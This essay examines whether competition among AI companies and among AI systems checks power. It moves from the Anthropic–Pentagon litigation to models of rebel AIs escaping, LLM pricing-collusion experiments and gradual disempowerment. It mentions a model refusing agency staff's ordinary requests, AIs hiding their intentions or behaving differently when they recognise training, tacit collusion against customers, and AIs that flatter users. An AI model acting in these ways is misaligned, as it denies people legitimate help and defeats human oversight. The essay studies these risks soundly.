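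The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law on federal supply chains. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the United States was at war, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained AI might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, while Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, criticised the decision.

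The majority's worry has some basis. Anthropic can't switch off a Claude model that the Pentagon already has, but the model might refuse an instruction because of its training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's requests, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The military can test a model for such refusals before using it, though no test covers everything. OpenAI's contract seems to carry a similar risk, because OpenAI controls filters that it can update while the military is using its models. The Pentagon accepted that risk from OpenAI, which makes it harder to believe that fear of a sudden shutdown was the whole reason for designating Anthropic.

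Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

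### Refusing, and going round a refusal

People who want many AI companies can find support in this case. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about a third of 1 per cent of its annualised revenue at the end of March. Anthropic says the blacklisting as a whole has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still had a record-breaking stock market listing in November. If all American AI work had taken place in a single national project, nobody could have refused and stayed in business. Staff could have resigned, but the government would have kept the models.

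However, Anthropic's other customers and suppliers could have left. Hegseth's order of 27 February barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which rent it computing power, both work for the Pentagon, as does Microsoft, which resells its models. If those companies had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing power it needs to run Claude. The formal designation was narrower and covered only national security systems, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm before Lin's first ruling. Some contractors were already looking for replacements, and one with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic could sustain its refusal because it had many other companies to do business with, and a judge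 stopped the government from taking that advantage away.

The case also supports doubts that rivals will restrain the powerful. Having many suppliers protects anyone who needs only one of them to agree, as the Pentagon did in this dispute. If each of five companies independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing to help with a surveillance programme, the government would have a 17 per cent chance of finding no help, compared with 70 per cent if there were only one company. The same arithmetic helped the residents' association in Ardenia find a lawyer. Michael made a similar point about the new agreements on 1 May, when he said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the Pentagon now had "diversity of supply".

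After the refusal, the Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work away from Anthropic, and in the meantime it used Claude in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker. It may never replace Anthropic entirely, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in the spring despite the ban. A supplier with something its competitors lack has more power to insist on terms, but only until they catch up.

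The ease of replacing Anthropic reassures supporters of the government. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to letting a supplier control lawful uses of a product the military depends on, because elected leaders answer to voters for those uses and companies do not. His argument is strong against a lone supplier, whose refusal would amount to a veto over the armed forces. With eight other suppliers ready to sign, Anthropic could only withdraw its own product. Having more suppliers makes a refusal easier to justify but less likely to change what the government does.

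Anthropic's refusal did have indirect effects. It made OpenAI's original terms look weak by comparison, which helped bring about the revision of 2 March, and the lawsuit revealed emails and testimony that would otherwise have stayed secret. In July OpenAI published principles that rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only a law of that kind would stop the Pentagon from switching to a more willing supplier.

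### Rules that reach every company

Governments can also pressure all AI companies at once. On 9 January, before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. In March the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, proposed similar terms. Other rules concern a model's own values rather than what the government may do with it.

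In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay to remove its model. A company may meet part of the requirement by disclosing its model's instructions or specification, which is a fairly mild demand. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and a new administration could decide differently.

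The order covers only what the government buys. Any customer may choose its supplier, and a ministry has good reason not to want a chatbot that lectures its staff. The danger is that a company might find it cheaper to give everyone the model that satisfies the government. A company could avoid this by adapting a separate version for officials, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, and leaving the public version unchanged. Smaller developers may not be able to afford two versions.

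Some states have tried to influence what models tell the public, and the federal government can push models in the opposite direction. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, alleging that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism and that this might breach consumer protection law. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. In a December 2025 order, Trump objected that the Colorado law might force models to give false answers, and he told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful output.

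Competition gives little protection here. If four companies receive the same demand and one resists, the other three can win favour by complying, and users will notice only if the answers visibly change. Courts are a better defence. In the Anthropic case, Lin relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which held that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring a speaker's business partners. But a company has to be willing to sue, and one that depends on federal contracts may prefer to adjust its model quietly.

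### Money in elections

AI companies and their leaders have funded both sides of the argument over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, had raised about $125 million by early 2026. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In a New York congressional primary, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored a law on frontier AI safety, while a group allied with Public First Action backed him.

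This is a real check by competitors, because a candidate whom one set of AI donors attacks can now find money from another. It is lopsided, however, with about six dollars on the other side for every dollar from Anthropic. It also works only on questions where the companies disagree. If every developer wanted to limit its liability for bad advice, no AI company would pay for advertisements opposing the limit. Users would have to raise the money themselves, which they seldom do, for the reasons Olson gave.

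### Rivals exposing one another's faults

During the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI and Anthropic each identified a weakness in the other's arrangements. OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced their technical safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record largely supports this claim about Anthropic, whose monitoring tool on Claude Gov could not intervene and did not report to the company. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that became public only because it leaked to a news site. The public learned something useful from both criticisms, but the companies were also defending their reputations.

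In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy because they were unsure, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. The tests depended on special access that each company gave the other. Earlier in August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude on commercial grounds, though it promised to keep allowing safety tests.

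Elon Musk did not need OpenAI's consent to make public its founders' emails about Google, openness and control. They came to light through the lawsuit he began against the company in 2024, while he was building xAI. As a competitor, he had the motive and the money to sue, and the court made the exposure possible.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some checks on AI companies come from outside evaluators rather than rivals. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for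 delays.

These evaluators can look for things that rivals cannot see, such as a company's use of unreleased models in its own research. They do not gain customers when a company fails, so they have less reason to exaggerate its faults. Because METR works inside both companies, it can compare them, although problems its methods miss may go unnoticed in both. Competition may have encouraged OpenAI to follow Anthropic's example, but the arrangement does not force either company to continue it.

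A law could require such access. Broadband Breakfast reports that in an October letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI supported annual independent audits and a requirement for effective shutdown controls. On 16 November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair.

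## Whether rival AI systems would restrain one another or act together

Lawsuits and audits restrain AI companies because the people who run those companies fear losing money and customers. Such measures would work less well on an AI that pursued its own aims, and if that AI outmatched people, perhaps only other AIs could stop it. Nobody can yet test directly whether other AIs would stop it. The evidence consists of arguments, simple models and experiments in which AIs compete on price.

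### A thousand AIs with strange aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with present methods would be fatal. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them, so an AI can end up wanting something nobody intended. They think a thousand AIs with slightly different strange aims would be no safer for people than one, and that at least some of the AIs would have to want people to flourish, and still want it after becoming powerful.

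Yudkowsky and Soares concede that building a great many AIs could help if developers could make one in ten good. People could then hope that the good ones would strike a deal on their behalf, perhaps for a tenth of the universe. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that caring about people in the right way is a very narrow target, and that developers are nowhere near hitting it 10 per cent of the time.

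Some people who hope for many AIs reply that an AI need not care about humanity as a whole, as long as it sides with its own user against other AIs. If a tenant's AI is even roughly loyal to the tenant, and the landlord's AI to the landlord, the two AIs will oppose each other more readily than they will combine against both people. Disloyal AIs might also struggle to agree, for example if one wanted to cover the land with solar panels and another wanted to cover it with forest. They could still divide the land, however, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939 despite their enmity.

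Loyalty may also put an AI at a disadvantage. If loyal AIs run slower, like the safe AI in Bostrom's example, the disloyal ones will tend to be stronger. So far, though, loyalty has often made AIs more useful, since a chatbot that follows instructions is easier to use than the raw model underneath. Pessimists doubt that the same training will work on an AI that can recognise when it is in training and behave accordingly.

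### Separate failures and shared ones

The disagreement depends largely on whether AIs would fail for separate reasons or for the same reason. If each of ten AIs has a 10 per cent chance of being loyal, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one is loyal is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a single AI.

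The loyalties of different AIs may be partly correlated. Suppose every developer uses the same training method, and there is an even chance that it has a flaw that makes all AIs disloyal. If there is no such flaw, each AI has a 20 per cent chance of being loyal. Overall, each AI therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being loyal.

| Number of AIs | Independent failures | Partly shared failures | Fully shared failures |
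|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 50% | 10% |

If AIs are disloyal partly for a shared reason, there is a limit to how much adding more of them can raise the chance that at least one is loyal. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the reason is shared, because no developer knows how to give an AI the right aims. They also think each AI's chance of being loyal is far below one in ten. If it were one in a million, even a thousand fully independent AIs would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a loyal one.

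The optimists can point to differences in developers' data, training methods and constitutions. But today's rival models often give the same wrong answers in exams, which suggests they are similar, although exams are a poor test of loyalty. The two sides may also be judging AIs by different standards. An AI could be loyal enough to take a tenant's side against a landlord and still not want what Yudkowsky and Soares think human survival requires.

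### When strength counts too

A loyal AI is little help if a disloyal one can overpower it. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* takes relative strength into account. It assumes that someone has learned how to make an AI look after any given person, and examines whether a group of such AIs could restrain one that went wrong anyway.

In the model, each AI has a random level of capability and some chance of turning against people. If a rebel has capability *x*, the other AIs can stop it when some number *M* of them satisfies:

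*a* × *M*^(−*c*) × (total capability of the *M* strongest others) > *x*

Here *c* measures how much AIs get in one another's way when they collaborate. When *c* is 0, their strengths add up, and when it is 1 or more, a group achieves no more than its strongest member. If it is easier for a rebel to escape than for others to catch it, for instance because it can hide its intentions until the right moment, *a* is below 1.

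Say a rebel AI has a capability of 10 and four other AIs have 4 each. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, the four have a combined capability of 16 and stop the rebel. If *c* is 0.5, they have only 8 and it escapes. With *c* still at 0.5, nine such AIs would have 12, enough to stop it, but only 6 if *a* fell to 0.5. If the AIs cannot collaborate at all, only the strongest one matters. Adding more AIs then doesn't help, and it does harm if stronger AIs are more likely to rebel.

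The post's inputs are guesses: an average 5 per cent chance that an AI rebels, a collaboration cost anywhere from 0 to 1, and an advantage that usually favours the rebel. On these inputs, while the AIs are fairly close in capability, the chance that a rebel escapes is at most 15 per cent with ten AIs and at most 1 per cent with 200, with 95 per cent confidence.

This protection depends on Brin's condition that the AIs stay roughly equal. It weakens if each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, because the gap between leaders and laggards then keeps widening. In the early scenario, an AI one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as capable as the median AI. In a later scenario, such an AI is about 24 times as capable, and even with 200 AIs the chance of an escape could easily exceed 10 per cent.

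The model also assumes that AIs fail independently and leaves out rebel AIs that help one another, as the author acknowledges. A flaw shared by every AI would again limit the protection that comes from having many of them.

### Agents that learn not to compete

AIs might also cooperate without sharing a flaw or communicating. In what economists call tacit collusion, rival sellers keep prices high without an agreement, each expecting the others to do the same. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether AI agents would do this. Two separate GPT-4 agents each set prices for a different seller. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price and then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperation.

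Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both companies would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the average price was still 1.69. When they instead repeated that profit mattered most, prices were substantially higher, and profits came close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers reran the second version with the much more capable GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average.

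The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They kept notes from round to round, and when Fish and colleagues rewound a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, that agent charged substantially more. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds. Telling them to prefer early profits to later ones, which should make a quick price cut more attractive, made almost no difference.

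A four-seller version of the market in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) shows why fear of retaliation can be enough to keep prices high. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. If the others then drop to the competitive price of 1.33, everyone earns 0.08 a round. After two rounds, the price-cutter has earned 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 it would have earned by holding its price. After three, it has earned 0.50 instead of 0.60.

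Lee used this market to test whether AIs from rival companies would collude less than copies of one AI. The sellers ran on cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table covers eight of the 11 combinations. In it, 0 per cent of the monopoly gain means competitive profits and 100 per cent means monopoly profits.

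| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers did badly because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Markets with more than one model captured 31 per cent of the gain on average, and single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The most collusive market had sellers from two companies. Gemini opened every run at 3.00, well above the monopoly price, then lowered its price but still settled above its rivals. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude lowered theirs after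 only about a fifth of new undercuts.

Among the mixed markets, only the one with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the single-model markets. The finding is fragile because, after correction for multiple comparisons, it remained significant on one statistical test but not on another. It is still the best experimental support for the hope that a variety of AIs protects the public, though it comes from four small models given one set of instructions. Lee expects the ranking of models to change within months.

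Other differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with sellers run on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one of them cared mainly about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data on its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left the markup at 21 per cent, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

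Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, which were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But Lee's four Claude sellers held prices more than 40 per cent above the competitive level, so the number of rivals that prevents collusion depends on the model and the market. The five-agent result therefore does not establish that a world with about five frontier developers would avoid collusion.

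Collusion can also become more stable when companies adjust their agents. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents held prices more steadily after an automated process refined their instructions, and they continued to do so in markets with different demand. Forbidding collusion may not work. According to Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Keppo and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a ban may vary by model.

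Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. According to Lee, profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

Each agent in these experiments did what its owner had asked, and this left customers worse off. Loyalty to a user therefore does not guarantee that AIs will check one another on behalf of everyone else. Shoppers' own AIs may not protect them enough either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shoppers' AI agents.

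The price experiments are weaker evidence about AIs uniting against their owners. Sellers have an obvious shared interest in high prices and can see at once when a rival cuts them, whereas AIs with different aims would first need a shared goal. The experiments bear more directly on the hope that rivals will expose one another's faults, because exposing a rival, like cutting prices, wins customers now and invites retaliation later. These studies did not test whether AIs would similarly learn to keep quiet about each other's faults.

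### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling or colluding. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in March 2021, describes how this could happen. A multipolar failure is a disaster that no single person or AI causes, in a world with many powerful AI systems.

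In his main story, companies buy software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Their products are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that they harm consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, people are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

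Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks keep up by automating themselves, or some countries loosen their rules to attract the new companies and stricter countries have to follow or decline. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Making one AI safe, or closing one company, would therefore not stop the process. He wants developers to build AIs with strong preferences against pushing people aside, and institutions that reduce the pressure to compete.

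Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why people might be unable to resist. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people, a dependence that Stead and Hobbs fear AI could end. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies mostly employ people to make things that other people want. If AI did the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

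With relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank towards zero. Companies run entirely by AI could dominate the economy just by growing faster, and the owners of companies with human managers might have little objection as long as their own companies were growing too. With absolute disempowerment, AIs would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities.

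Resistance in one area might fail because of pressure from another. Voters could try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that profit from automation would have more and more money to influence lawmakers and public opinion. No AI in this account has to seek power. The rivalry that Brin relies on to keep AIs in check displaces people, because anyone who slows down to keep humans in charge loses ground to someone who does not.

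### Who would lose control

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this argument mostly leads to a concentration of power rather than to everyone losing it. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies and the computers, and AIs could invest the income for them. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. Most people might lose their influence, but owners and officials would keep theirs. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though developers have solved the technical problem of making AIs do what people want.

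Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that formal ownership may not give the owner control. HM Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Kulveit also expects many AIs to work for institutions, whose nominal leaders often serve the institution more than they direct it.

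Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne after defying Parliament. Later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. If that is the right comparison, AIs would first have to overthrow some governments. That is close to a sudden takeover, and gradual disempowerment was meant to be an alternative to that scenario.

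Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks people with money will decide what kind of culture AIs produce. Kulveit replies that whoever produces most of a culture shapes what people want. He cites anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have little money yet influence American politics. A commenter thinks the danger is smaller because people can watch and read only so much. If supporters of human control paid for just 1 per cent of AI-made content, that share might be as entertaining as the rest, and people might prefer it.

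A reply to the LessWrong post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AIs, which let people correct them, would solve the problem. That depends on who corrects them. An AI that accepts every correction from its company will still help the company replace its staff, and the company will still face rivals that are replacing theirs.

Time may be a better safeguard. Davidson thinks people would understand a slow process far better once it had begun, and could use AI to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If ordinary people's incomes fell first, they would buy less, so AI developers might lose some of the revenue that pays for progress, and the process could slow down.

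Davidson then tried to make the strongest case for the argument he was criticising. He imagined about 20 frontier developers in several rival blocs, with hundreds of companies adapting their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, so honest AIs lose business. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AIs that put their own goals ahead of their owners'. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but he still thinks it unlikely, partly because he expects power to end up in fewer hands, and a small group could more easily agree to stop.
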